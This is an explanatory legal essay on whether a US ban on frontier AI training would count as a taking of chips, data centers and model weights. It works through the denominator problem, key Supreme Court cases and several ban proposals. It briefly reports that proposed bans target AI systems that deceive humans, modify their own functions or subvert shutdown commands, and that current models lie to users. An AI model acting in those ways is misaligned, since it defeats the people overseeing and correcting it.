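# Takings claims against a frontier AI ban that leaves tool AI lawful: choosing and applying the denominator

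## Why the measure of loss decides the claim

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. It covers outright seizure, and since 1922 courts have also applied it to some regulations that leave owners in possession of their property but destroy much of its value. A federal ban on building superintelligent AI would be a regulation of this kind, and the owners of the chips, data centers and models it affected could sue for compensation.

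Suppose a firm owns a training cluster of tens of thousands of specialized chips in one data center. Congress forbids frontier training, meaning the training of general AI models at or above a scale or capability set by statute. Tool AI, which here means narrow systems (such as a program that reads medical scans) and existing general models, stays lawful. The firm may not train its next model on the cluster, but it may keep running its current ones there. The chips still work, and no official has entered the building. The firm's lawyers could argue that it has lost everything, since it built the cluster for frontier training and can no longer do any. The government's lawyers could argue that the firm has lost one use of equipment that has other uses, and that it owns a great deal of other property. Both answers are accurate and describe the same financial loss, but the two sides measure that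 loss against different property. Lawyers call the property used for this comparison the denominator.

The example is close to positions people now hold. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the campaign group ControlAI supports a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence but opposes a domestic ban on building data centers. No court has ruled on a ban like this, so everything here about how takings law would treat one is inferred from cases about coal, land and railway stations. AI firms have begun to invoke the Takings Clause, though. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal court refused a preliminary injunction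 because xAI had not shown that such high-level disclosures threatened any secret, and xAI appealed.

### What the cluster does

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn an input into an output. Developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. Their software runs text or other data through the model, compares the output with what the data contain, calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process. A frontier model needs an enormous number of these rounds, which take weeks or months on thousands of chips working as a single machine.

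The chips are processors that carry out many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units or similar chips. They must exchange results constantly during a training run, so a developer pays for both the chips and fast links between them.

After the main training run, the developer trains the model further, on examples of good answers or by rewarding success at tasks, until it works as an assistant or an agent. This post-training also changes the weights, and a ban's drafters would have to decide whether it counts as frontier training or as permitted work on an existing model.

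Inference is running a finished model to produce answers. The weights stay fixed, and the operator can divide the work into many separate jobs that need much less traffic across the cluster than training does. Chips that train models can generally do inference too. Most of the legal argument depends on this fact, because it means a ban on frontier training would leave the cluster with a residual value, which is what it is worth in its best remaining lawful use. It is harder to say how much of that value would survive if many firms tried to move their idled compute to inference at once.

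The weights are a separate asset from the hardware. Musser notes that a mathematical process produces them, without the human author that copyright requires, so developers protect them as trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be private property under the Takings Clause. A developer could therefore bring a claim over its models as well as its machines.

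### From seizure to regulation

A physical taking is the government's seizure or occupation of property, and it normally requires payment however small the share taken. Justice O'Connor (2005), writing for the Supreme Court in *Lingle v. Chevron*, gave as examples the government's seizure and operation of a coal mine to prevent a national strike, and a state law that forced landlords to let cable companies install equipment on their buildings. If federal officers seized the firm's chips or ran the cluster themselves, the firm would have a physical takings claim regardless of what else it owned. Taking over the company raises a similar objection. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders, which it describes as expropriation, would violate the Takings Clause if Congress enacted it. A ban on a use, by contrast, leaves the owner with title and possession.

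That difference costs owners money. A federal agency ordered a California water district to divert less water from the Santa Clara River, and an appeals court held that the order was not a possessory act. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines California Water District's Takings Case* (2026), the Supreme Court refused in March to review that ruling. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting the district, complains in its notice of the outcome, *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026), that the "regulatory" label greatly reduces an owner's chance of payment. This is the view of an advocate whose side lost, but the record of such claims supports it.

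A regulatory taking is a restriction on use so severe that the government must pay as if it had taken the property. The idea goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922). In 1878 the coal company had sold the surface of a lot under a deed in which it kept the right to remove all the coal beneath and the buyer accepted the risk of damage from mining. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which forbade mining anthracite in a way that made houses, streets or public buildings sink. The Mahons, who held the surface under the 1878 deed, sued under the act to stop the company from mining beneath their home.

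Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, conceded that government "hardly could go on" if it had to pay for every fall in value caused by a change in the law. But he thought a large enough fall did require payment, and courts still quote his rule: "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking." One fact to consider was "the extent of the diminution." He gave no figure for how much was too much, and called it a question of degree. He thought the Kohler Act had gone too far because making it commercially impracticable to mine certain coal had very nearly the same effect as appropriating or destroying it.

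Justice Louis Brandeis dissented on two grounds, both of which would help a government defend an AI ban. He argued first that a restriction protecting the public from danger is not a taking, because it only stops a harmful use. Second, he wrote that values are relative, so a court should compare the coal that must stay in the ground with the whole property, including the coal the company could still mine. An owner, he added, could not gain greater rights against the public by dividing the land into surface and subsoil. Holmes had focused on the reserved right to the coal, which Pennsylvania law recognized as an estate in land, and he saw the act as abolishing it. In the AI firm's case, a court following Holmes would look at what the ban did to the right to train, while one following Brandeis would look at its effect on the whole cluster, or on everything the firm owns.

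### The loss as a fraction

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to Pennsylvania coal in *Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987) and stated the problem as a piece of arithmetic. A court compares the value that a regulation has removed with the value that remains, so it must first define the unit of property "whose value is to furnish the denominator of the fraction," a phrase the justices took from a 1967 article by the legal scholar Frank Michelman. The fraction is:

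Share of value lost = (value before − value after) ÷ value before

The top line, the value that the regulation removes, is the numerator. Suppose that the cluster was worth 1 billion dollars before the ban and is worth 0.4 billion afterwards, as a place to run existing models. Suppose too that all of the firm's data centers, this one included, were worth 6 billion, and that the ban does not affect the others. In billions of dollars:

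All the data centers: (6.0 − 5.4) ÷ 6.0 = 10%

The cluster alone: (1.0 − 0.4) ÷ 1.0 = 60%

The ban destroys $0.6 billion in both lines. Property the ban doesn't affect adds the same amount to the value before and the value after, so it drops out of the numerator and enlarges the denominator. The firm can argue that the relevant property is narrower still, just the right to do frontier training on the cluster. That right was worth $0.6 billion before the ban and nothing after it, so the loss is 100%.

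Lawyers call this last move severance. The trouble is that it can make any restriction look like a total loss, because a forbidden use defined as a separate property has lost all its value. In *Keystone*, a newer Pennsylvania statute required mining companies to leave a little under 27 million tons of coal in the ground to support the surface. The 13 mines concerned held more than 1.46 billion tons, so the restricted share was less than 2%. The companies asked the Court to look only at the 27 million tons, all of which they had lost. The majority refused, observing that on that reasoning an ordinary rule that keeps buildings some distance from the property line would be a taking of the strip of land along the line.

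The wide denominator has a weakness too, because it makes almost any loss look small if the owner is large enough. The same ban on the same cluster might cost a start-up most of what it has but cost one of the largest technology companies a fraction of one percent. The Court adopted a multifactor test for land in *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), but it has never said how to define the relevant property when the asset is a cluster of chips. The older cases may not be settled either. Wolf (2026) argues in *Cornerstones and Keystones* that the Court under Chief Justice John Roberts has been overruling takings precedents by stealth, neutralizing or ignoring their essential language.

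### Why 100% differs from 60%

Courts apply different rules to complete and partial losses. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of a property is a total taking. The government must then pay, without any balancing, unless long-standing principles of nuisance or property law already barred the use. Whether this rule applies to property other than land is disputed.

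Courts judge a partial loss under the three-factor Penn Central test, named after a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal in New York. The first factor is the regulation's economic impact on the owner, and the fraction is the natural measure of that impact. The second is how far the regulation interfered with investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could reasonably count on when it invested. The third is the character of the government's action, which favors the owner if the action resembles a physical invasion and favors the government if it is a general program that adjusts benefits and burdens for the common good.

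Owners rarely win under this test. An article for the Federalist Society, written before the Court decided *Murr*, reports Adam Pomeroy's count of appeals in three federal circuits through 2011, including the circuit that would hear an AI claim. Owners won four of the 41 cases in which the judges reached the merits. A firm that persuades a court that its loss is 100% is close to payment, while a firm with a loss of 60% faces a test under which owners lose about nine times in ten, if that count is still a fair guide.

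In a 2017 SCOTUSblog article, *In regulatory takings case, court announces a new test*, Miriam Seifter argued that a different denominator might not change many results, because the Penn Central test gives judges so much discretion. She pointed out that the dissenters in *Murr* rejected the majority's way of choosing the unit but did not dispute that the owners had suffered no taking. Her point is fair when the choice is between a 10% loss and a 60% loss, since both are partial. It has less force when one candidate unit puts the loss at 100%, and an AI ban offers the claimant several such units.

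Even strong evidence that a ban on frontier training would fail to prevent superintelligence would not help owners show that the government had taken their property. In *Lingle*, the Supreme Court held that whether a regulation actually advances a legitimate public purpose is a due process question and has no place in takings law.

### Where the owner sues, and for what

The owner's claim would go to the Court of Federal Claims because it is against the United States. Section 1491 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, the core of the Tucker Act, gives that court power to decide money claims against the United States that rest on the Constitution. This specialized court typically hears cases about tax refunds, federal contracts, government employees' pay and takings, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 1992-present*. Judge Dyk (2008), in a case that two Guam helicopter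 companies brought against the Federal Aviation Administration, explained that no other court can hear a regulatory takings claim for more than $10,000. A claim over a training cluster would be for far more than that. Appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, as LSU Law Center's *The Tucker Act* explains, and from there only to the Supreme Court, if it agrees to take the case. In practice, the Federal Circuit's way of choosing the denominator would therefore matter more to an AI firm than any other appeals court's.

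An owner who wins a takings claim generally receives money. O'Connor stressed in *Lingle* that the clause allows takings on the condition that the government pays for them. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that governments "need not fear" that courts will block their actions so long as owners have some way to obtain compensation afterwards. The Court noted that Congress provided a way to obtain compensation for federal takings in the Tucker Act of 1887. A court may block a law if the statute provides no route to payment. Musser reports that a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on the disclosure of tobacco ingredients partly for that reason. A federal ban would not have this defect unless Congress closed the Court of Federal Claims to the affected owners. If the government lost a takings case over the ban, it would therefore owe compensation,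 but the ban would stay in force.

The usual measure of that debt is fair market value. The Supreme Court departed from it in June 2026 for homes and land that governments sell to collect unpaid tax, but kept it for eminent domain, according to *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026), a post by lawyers for the owners in that case. In the example above, the market value destroyed is 0.6 billion dollars whichever denominator the court picks, so the choice mainly affects whether the government pays, rather than how much.

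Compensation across the industry could be very large. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, puts the 2025 investment of Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in AI and data centers at about $342 billion. Much of that equipment is used for inference or could be switched to it, so the figure is not an estimate of a ban's cost. But it indicates how, after a series of successful claims, Congress might repeal a ban rather than pay, even if no court had struck it down.

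## Reading a ban for what it seizes, forbids and leaves lawful

The denominator matters only for a regulatory taking, but one statute can restrict property in some clauses and seize it in others. Before measuring any loss, a court or litigant therefore has to list separately the property the government seizes or destroys, the uses it forbids, and the uses it leaves lawful. Drafters rarely write out the lawful uses, so the reader usually has to infer them from what the prohibitions don't cover.

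A bill's labels are a poor guide to this sorting. "Consolidation" of chips can mean a storage rule or a confiscation, and a "ban" on possessing something can leave its owner with less than a one-month "seizure" would. It helps to ask who will physically control the asset once the clause takes effect, and what that person may do with it.

### Raisins, union organizers and the right to exclude

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) arose from a federal program, dating from the 1930s, that propped up raisin prices by keeping part of the crop off the open market. A committee under the Department of Agriculture told growers to set aside 47% of their crop in one of the seasons at issue and 30% in the next. The committee took title to those raisins, sold them in markets such as exports or gave them away, and returned any money left after its costs to the growers. Marvin and Laura Horne, who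 grew and handled raisins in California, refused to hand theirs over. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of more than $200,000.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, treated the raisin program as a physical taking. He held that the Takings Clause protects personal property from physical appropriation just as it protects land, so an owner of chips and servers could rely on the same rule. The program was a taking even though the Hornes had kept more than half of their crop and a right to any leftover proceeds. Roberts conceded that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much, but he thought the difference mattered because the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends." The nearest AI equivalent of a limit on raisin production is a cap on the computation in a training run.

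Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, would have found a physical taking only if the owner had lost every right in the property, and the Hornes still had their claim to the proceeds. Her test would make it much safer for a government to hold an AI firm's chips while letting the firm collect the revenue, but no other justice joined her.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the physical rule to intermittent entry. A California regulation let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the state had appropriated the growers' right to exclude outsiders. The time limits on access affected only how much the state owed. Where a regulation physically appropriates property, he wrote, "a per se taking has occurred, and *Penn Central* has no place."

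Under the majority opinion, an isolated trespass is not a taking, and neither is an entry that long-standing law already allowed, such as a lawful search. The government may also make access a condition of a permit or license if the condition serves the permit's purpose and is roughly proportionate to the project's effects. Roberts used this last exception to protect ordinary health and safety inspections. In his view, the California rule did not qualify because it was not related to any benefit the growers received or any risk they posed to the public. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought California had merely regulated the right to exclude, and he doubted that the exceptions gave governments enough guidance. An AI ban that relies on inspectors would raise the question of whether these exceptions cover their visits.

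### The MIRI draft: a cap on training

The most detailed ban proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Such a treaty would need domestic law to implement it, and American owners would bring takings claims against the United States over that law's effects on their property.

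The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps that a chip performs. It forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 require neither. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training lets a firm keep adapting an old model but stops it from building a new one and calling the work "post-training".

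A large training cluster would reach these limits quickly. Roughly, 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 20 minutes and reach the prohibited total in about 35 hours, assuming that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training and that the run achieves 40% of that. A firm planning a three-month training run on that cluster would have to stop on the second day. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that they describe as near the frontier, took four to five times the permitted amount.

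The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable, because better algorithms would let a developer get a stronger model from the same number of operations. Inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. A firm's unpublished training techniques are therefore another asset for the lists. If a technique isn't on the whitelist, the firm still owns the secret but can't use it in any run that needs approval.

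The draft still leaves a fairly long list of uses lawful. Owners may keep running existing models, train small models freely and train medium-sized ones with permission. The draft also makes exceptions for application-specific AI in fields such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that a country could break the agreement quickly if the chips still existed, but they left the chips in existence to preserve the safe use of existing models. A government defending the ban could cite that choice as evidence that the aim was to stop a use and spare the equipment.

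Uses that are lawful at first might not stay lawful, for two reasons. The coalition could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect, so a cluster with a permitted use one year might lose it the next. The permission to run old models also depends on the assumption that they are safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if someone had already trained a system able to cause catastrophe, or to automate much of AI development, governments would need to control inference too. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A drafter who copied the MIRI terms now would have to decide whether inference on the newest models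 should still be lawful. For the owner of idled compute, that decision could matter more than the exact training threshold.

### Does moving chips to a monitored site seize them?

The location clause is the hardest part of the MIRI draft to classify. It forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover even modest clusters. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP on the assumptions above, which helps explain why the draft allows groups of that size. Private owners could keep title to chips in the monitored facilities, but that alone doesn't settle whether the government has taken something. The answer probably depends on how a statute implemented the rule.

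In the first case, the firm's own data center becomes the monitored facility. The firm keeps the chips in its building, chooses which permitted jobs they run and collects the revenue, but the draft would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. An owner would cite *Cedar Point* and argue that if access for three hours a day for part of the year was a taking, a permanent inspector's access must be one too. The government would reply that its inspectors verify compliance with a safety rule, whereas the organizers in *Cedar Point* came to recruit. It could compare its inspectors with the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at nuclear power plants.

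The government's reply is stronger if the ban makes large clusters subject to a license, since *Cedar Point* allows access as a license condition. The owner could still cite *Horne*. The Agriculture Department had argued there that growers gave up part of their crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest, and Roberts rejected this because selling raisins is not a special benefit from the government. He contrasted raisins with the hazardous pesticides in *Monsanto*. An AI firm would say that running computers it already owns is like selling raisins, and the government would say that a cluster able to train a forbidden system is like making pesticides. The government probably has the stronger argument if the inspectors look only at what verification requires. Its argument would be weaker if the rule let them move freely through the firm's offices or copy its files.

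Suppose the firm must ship its chips to another private company's approved site. If the firm can choose the host, operate the chips remotely and sell them when it likes, the rule looks like a limit on where someone may store explosives. The rule also lets the firm split the cluster into groups of 16 instead, which would ruin it as a single machine but might preserve some use for each chip. A court would more likely call this rule a use restriction, and the freight bill and lost computing time would count toward its economic impact. The emptied building is a separate asset with its own loss. Forced relocation could still become a taking if the firm had no real choice of host or could not get the chips back.

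The claim becomes much stronger if the government owns the monitored site and officials decide when the chips run. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the coal mine seizure that O'Connor mentioned in *Lingle*, the government left the company's managers to run the mine as government agents, and the Supreme Court still found a taking. A firm that kept title to chips in federal custody and received the income from them could rely on both *Pewee Coal* and *Horne*. The government would owe something even if it held the cluster for only a few months, though the payment might be closer to rent than to the purchase price.

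Monitoring hardware raises a smaller version of the same problem. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would reduce the need for visits. If officials attached a government-owned device to every server, the nearest case would be O'Connor's other example, the cable equipment in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982). The Court noted that a law requiring landlords to supply the equipment themselves might be different, because they would then own it. A statute that ordered chip owners to buy and install an approved device would fit that distinction, and the cost to them would be a burden of regulation.

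MIRI's commentary on the draft mentions eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. Congress could use that power to buy the large clusters outright, so nobody would need to argue about the denominator for those chips. The rest of the program could still regulate the chips that stayed in private hands.

### The Sanders-Casar bill: a ban defined by capability

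Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It is still the closest thing to an actual ban that takings lawyers can read. The bill's permanent prohibition depends on what a system can do, whereas the MIRI draft relies mostly on counts of operations.

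The definition of artificial superintelligence changed before the bill was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar that preceded the bill's text, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the introduced version requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Under either version, a system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Requiring a system to beat human performance rather than match it narrows the main ban, which helps owners keep their present models and helps the government show that the owners have kept something.

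A second prohibition widens the ban further. It applies to traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, which the bill calls precursor characteristics, and the text names six of them. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company. One listed characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. An earlier announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the ban as covering systems able to subvert shutdown commands.

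The bill would also pause advanced AI, which it defines by scale. Stan puts the threshold at 10^25 training operations, ten times MIRI's prohibited level. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that developers would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. On the earlier assumptions, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about two weeks, so during the pause the firm could use it to train a model the size of gpt-oss-120B but not a much larger one. Whether the firm could then keep that model would depend on the precursor list.

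The most important dispute about the bill is whether it covers models already in use. Reason argues that it does, citing the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities correspond to traits listed in the bill. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The two positions are compatible, because a narrow medical program might remain legal while every leading general model became illegal.

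Reason's reading is hard to dismiss on the wording it quotes. A government lawyer could argue that "automate" means carrying out the whole research process without people, which would spare a model that only writes code for human researchers. But the same trait also covers greatly accelerating research. The trait of deceiving humans may cover even more models, since Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to their users despite their developers' efforts. The owner of a general model could not safely assume that the model would stay lawful, even though a press release doesn't bind a court and judges tend to read unclear criminal laws narrowly.

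This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to argue inconsistently. To defend itself against enforcement, the firm would say that its model has none of the traits. In the Court of Federal Claims, it would do better to say that the ban covers the model and has destroyed its value. The government would want a broad reading for enforcement and a narrow one for compensation. A court might well tell the firm to wait, because a regulatory takings claim is normally premature until the agency in charge has reached a final position on what the owner may do, and the agency responsible under this bill doesn't exist yet.

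Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, which then repeats the process. Reason reports that Casar called it an important priority for the new Congress. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the larger bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. Depending on the definition, which nobody has published, a bill limited to self-improvement might leave ordinary inference lawful, and perhaps some large training runs.

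### Does deleting weights take them?

The Sanders-Casar bill affects chips and model weights differently. A company that could no longer run a forbidden model would still have its hardware, which it could use for permitted systems. A ban on possession would leave the company none of the weights, because it would have to get rid of every copy. The bill would also have the new department supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems and the removal of dangerous capabilities from others. Removal is the milder remedy. If retraining took away a model's ability to subvert a shutdown command and the company could go on selling the model, the order would look like a safety recall. Destruction is closer to what happened to the Hornes' raisins, except that nobody receives the property.

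The government would stress that difference. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a state ban on possessing devices that make guns fire faster. Over a dissent, it read *Horne* as covering only property that passes to the government or to someone the government chooses. The Maryland owners had to give up their devices, but the state did not require them to hand the devices to anyone. An AI firm that erased its own weights under a federal order would be in much the same position. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down red cedars without paying them for the value of the standing trees, because the cedars carried a disease that could destroy the value of nearby apple orchards. Those owners could keep the timber, but a firm that erased its weights would have nothing left of them.

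The Federal Circuit, which would hear the appeal, has issued decisions that further support the government but don't fit perfectly. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), federal agents seized a wholesaler's drugs as evidence against someone else and kept them until they expired. The court refused to compensate the innocent wholesaler because the government had seized the drugs to enforce the criminal law and so had not taken them for public use. That reasoning could cover the seizure of a forbidden model, though the government would be seizing it as contraband rather than as evidence.

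*McCutchen v. United States* (2021) concerned a federal rule that required owners of bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire rapidly, to destroy or surrender them without payment. The Federal Circuit rejected the takings claim. It reasoned that when the owners bought their bump stocks, federal law already banned machine guns and gave an agency power to interpret that ban, so their title had always carried the risk of such a rule. The Supreme Court later decided in *Garland v. Cargill* that the statute did not cover bump stocks. An AI developer could easily distinguish *McCutchen*, because no federal statute banned superintelligence, or anything resembling the listed precursor traits, when today's firms trained their models.

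Under these cases, a court would more likely than not treat compulsory deletion as a restriction rather than a physical taking. An owner could still bring a serious claim under *Horne*, because the Supreme Court has never said whether forcing an owner to destroy personal property counts as appropriating it. The government would weaken its case if it kept a copy of the weights to study them or run them for public purposes, because it would then be acquiring the property for itself. Disclosure to outsiders could also destroy the trade secret, which *Monsanto* treats as property. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their own plan could leak sensitive information.

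The owner could still claim a taking if deletion were classed as a restriction. A model that nobody may possess is worth nothing to its owner, so if the weights are the relevant property, the loss is 100%. The government would then have to argue for a wider denominator or dispute that the total-taking rule applies to personal property. It would have a separate defense if the owner had committed a crime, because lawful forfeiture after a violation is not usually a taking. Sanders and Casar propose punishing violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the state could keep a car used in a crime without compensating its innocent co-owner. That holding helps the government against a firm that built a forbidden system after the ban, but much less against one that built its model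 lawfully and deleted it on the day the ban took effect.

### Bans that leave most compute alone

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that nobody build AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and that developers build tool AI instead. Tool AI, as he uses the term, can be very capable and even fairly general, so long as it lacks the full combination and people can control it. To support this, he proposes strict liability for the most dangerous combinations and caps on computation of 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 operations a second for running one.

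These caps are far looser than MIRI's. The cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and its peak speed is a fifth of the limit on running a system. Its owner would lose almost nothing from the caps themselves and would have trouble claiming even a serious partial loss. The caps would affect a firm with several hundred thousand newer chips, and also one that bought its cluster to build the kind of autonomous general system Aguirre wants to exclude.

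The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced as S. 4214 in March, would instead stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center, but not from operating an existing one, even for frontier training. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly ended it. An owner with a finished site would lose little at first, while an owner with a half-built one would have to stop work, since no construction may "commence or proceed." The bill doesn't define upgrading, so the owner of a finished site couldn't tell whether replacing old chips with faster ones was lawful.

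S. 4214 would also restrict resale by prohibiting the export of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying models at scale, to countries without comparable laws. A firm that hoped to recover its money by selling idled compute abroad might find no lawful buyer. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, but the bill provides for no continuous presence like the one in the MIRI draft, so a claim under *Cedar Point* would be weak. The bill would not transfer or destroy any chips.

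The table lists the uses each proposal appears to leave to owners who comply. For Aguirre's proposal, it covers only the caps, because liability would depend on the particular system.

| Asset | MIRI draft | Sanders-Casar bill | Aguirre's caps | S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inference on existing models; training below 10^22 FLOP, or up to 10^24 with approval; groups above 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites | Running permitted models; during the pause, training below 10^25 operations if the system has no banned trait | Training up to 10^27 FLOP; running a system at up to 10^20 operations a second | All present uses in existing centers; limited export |
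| Finished data center | Housing chips if monitored; other computing | Housing chips for any permitted system | Housing chips for work within the caps | Operation as built, without upgrades |
| Half-built data center | Completion as a monitored site, or for other computing | Completion for permitted systems | Completion for work within the caps | No further construction until the moratorium ends |
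| Weights of an existing model | Inference; post-training up to 10^23 FLOP | Possession and use only if the model is not superintelligent and has no precursor trait; a charter later to sell advanced models | Inference within the speed cap | Inference and further training |
| Unpublished training methods | Use in small runs, if the research rules allow; approved methods only in monitored runs | Use on permitted systems | Use within the caps | Unrestricted use |

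## How courts choose the unit of property

When a ban leaves owners in possession of their property, their lawyers will want to define the denominator as narrowly as possible, so that it covers only what the ban forbids. *Making or Breaking the Takings Claim* (Brown 2017) explains that a total taking requires a denominator virtually equal to the numerator. Since 1978 the Supreme Court has usually refused to let owners define the denominator this narrowly. The Federal Circuit has been more willing, and in one case an owner who would otherwise have lost won $4.2 million because of the unit the court chose. Nearly all of the decisions concern land.

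### Air rights, feathers and coal

New York City designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark in 1967. Its owner, the Penn Central Transportation Company, needed money. *A New, New Takings Analysis Blooms in New York* recounts that the company leased the space above the building to a firm that planned a 50-story office tower over the waiting room. The city's landmarks commission had to approve any change to the exterior, and it rejected the plans. Penn Central claimed that the city had taken its air rights, meaning the right to build above the terminal. It wanted their full market value, regardless of what the rest of the property was worth.

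In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), Justice William Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court, called this argument "quite simply untenable." The Court had already upheld limits on how high owners could build, how deep they could dig and how much of a lot they had to leave open. Each of those limits would have been a taking if the restricted space counted as separate property. Brennan wrote that courts should look at the owner's rights in "the parcel as a whole," and the rule is now known by that phrase. The parcel here was the city tax block designated as the landmark site. Penn Central had conceded that it could earn a reasonable return from the terminal, so its loss on that parcel was only partial, and it lost under the balancing test that now carries its name.

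Brennan could have chosen a much larger unit. New York's highest court had held that some of the income from Penn Central's extensive nearby real estate should count as income from the terminal. In *Lucas*, Justice Antonin Scalia later called the state court's approach "extreme" and "unsupportable." Brennan's own opinion was less clear about whether an owner's other property counts. City law let Penn Central transfer its unused building rights to other lots in the area, and he treated those rights as reducing the burden on the company. According to a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), Brennan sent conflicting messages by telling courts to focus on one site and then looking at what the owner could do on others.

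The Court applied the same rule to personal property a year later. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), dealers had lawfully acquired artifacts containing eagle feathers, but federal rules forbade them to sell the artifacts, which left them little use for their goods. *Murr v. Wisconsin and the Inherent Limits of Regulatory Takings* (Butler 2019) explains that the Court found no taking because the owners could still possess, enjoy, donate and bequeath the artifacts. The Court compared ownership to a bundle of rights and held that destroying one strand is not a taking, at least where the owner holds the full bundle, "because the aggregate must be viewed in its entirety."

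The Court has not always looked at the whole bundle of rights. *Hodel v. Irving* (1987) concerned a statute under which very small shares in Indian land passed to the tribe when the owner died. The owners kept full use of their shares during their lives, but the Court still found a taking of the right to leave them to heirs. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Murr v. Wisconsin* cites this as a case in which the Court effectively made a single right the denominator. *Hodel* is useful to owners, but it concerned a right that people had held for centuries, and the Court has not extended it to an ordinary commercial use.

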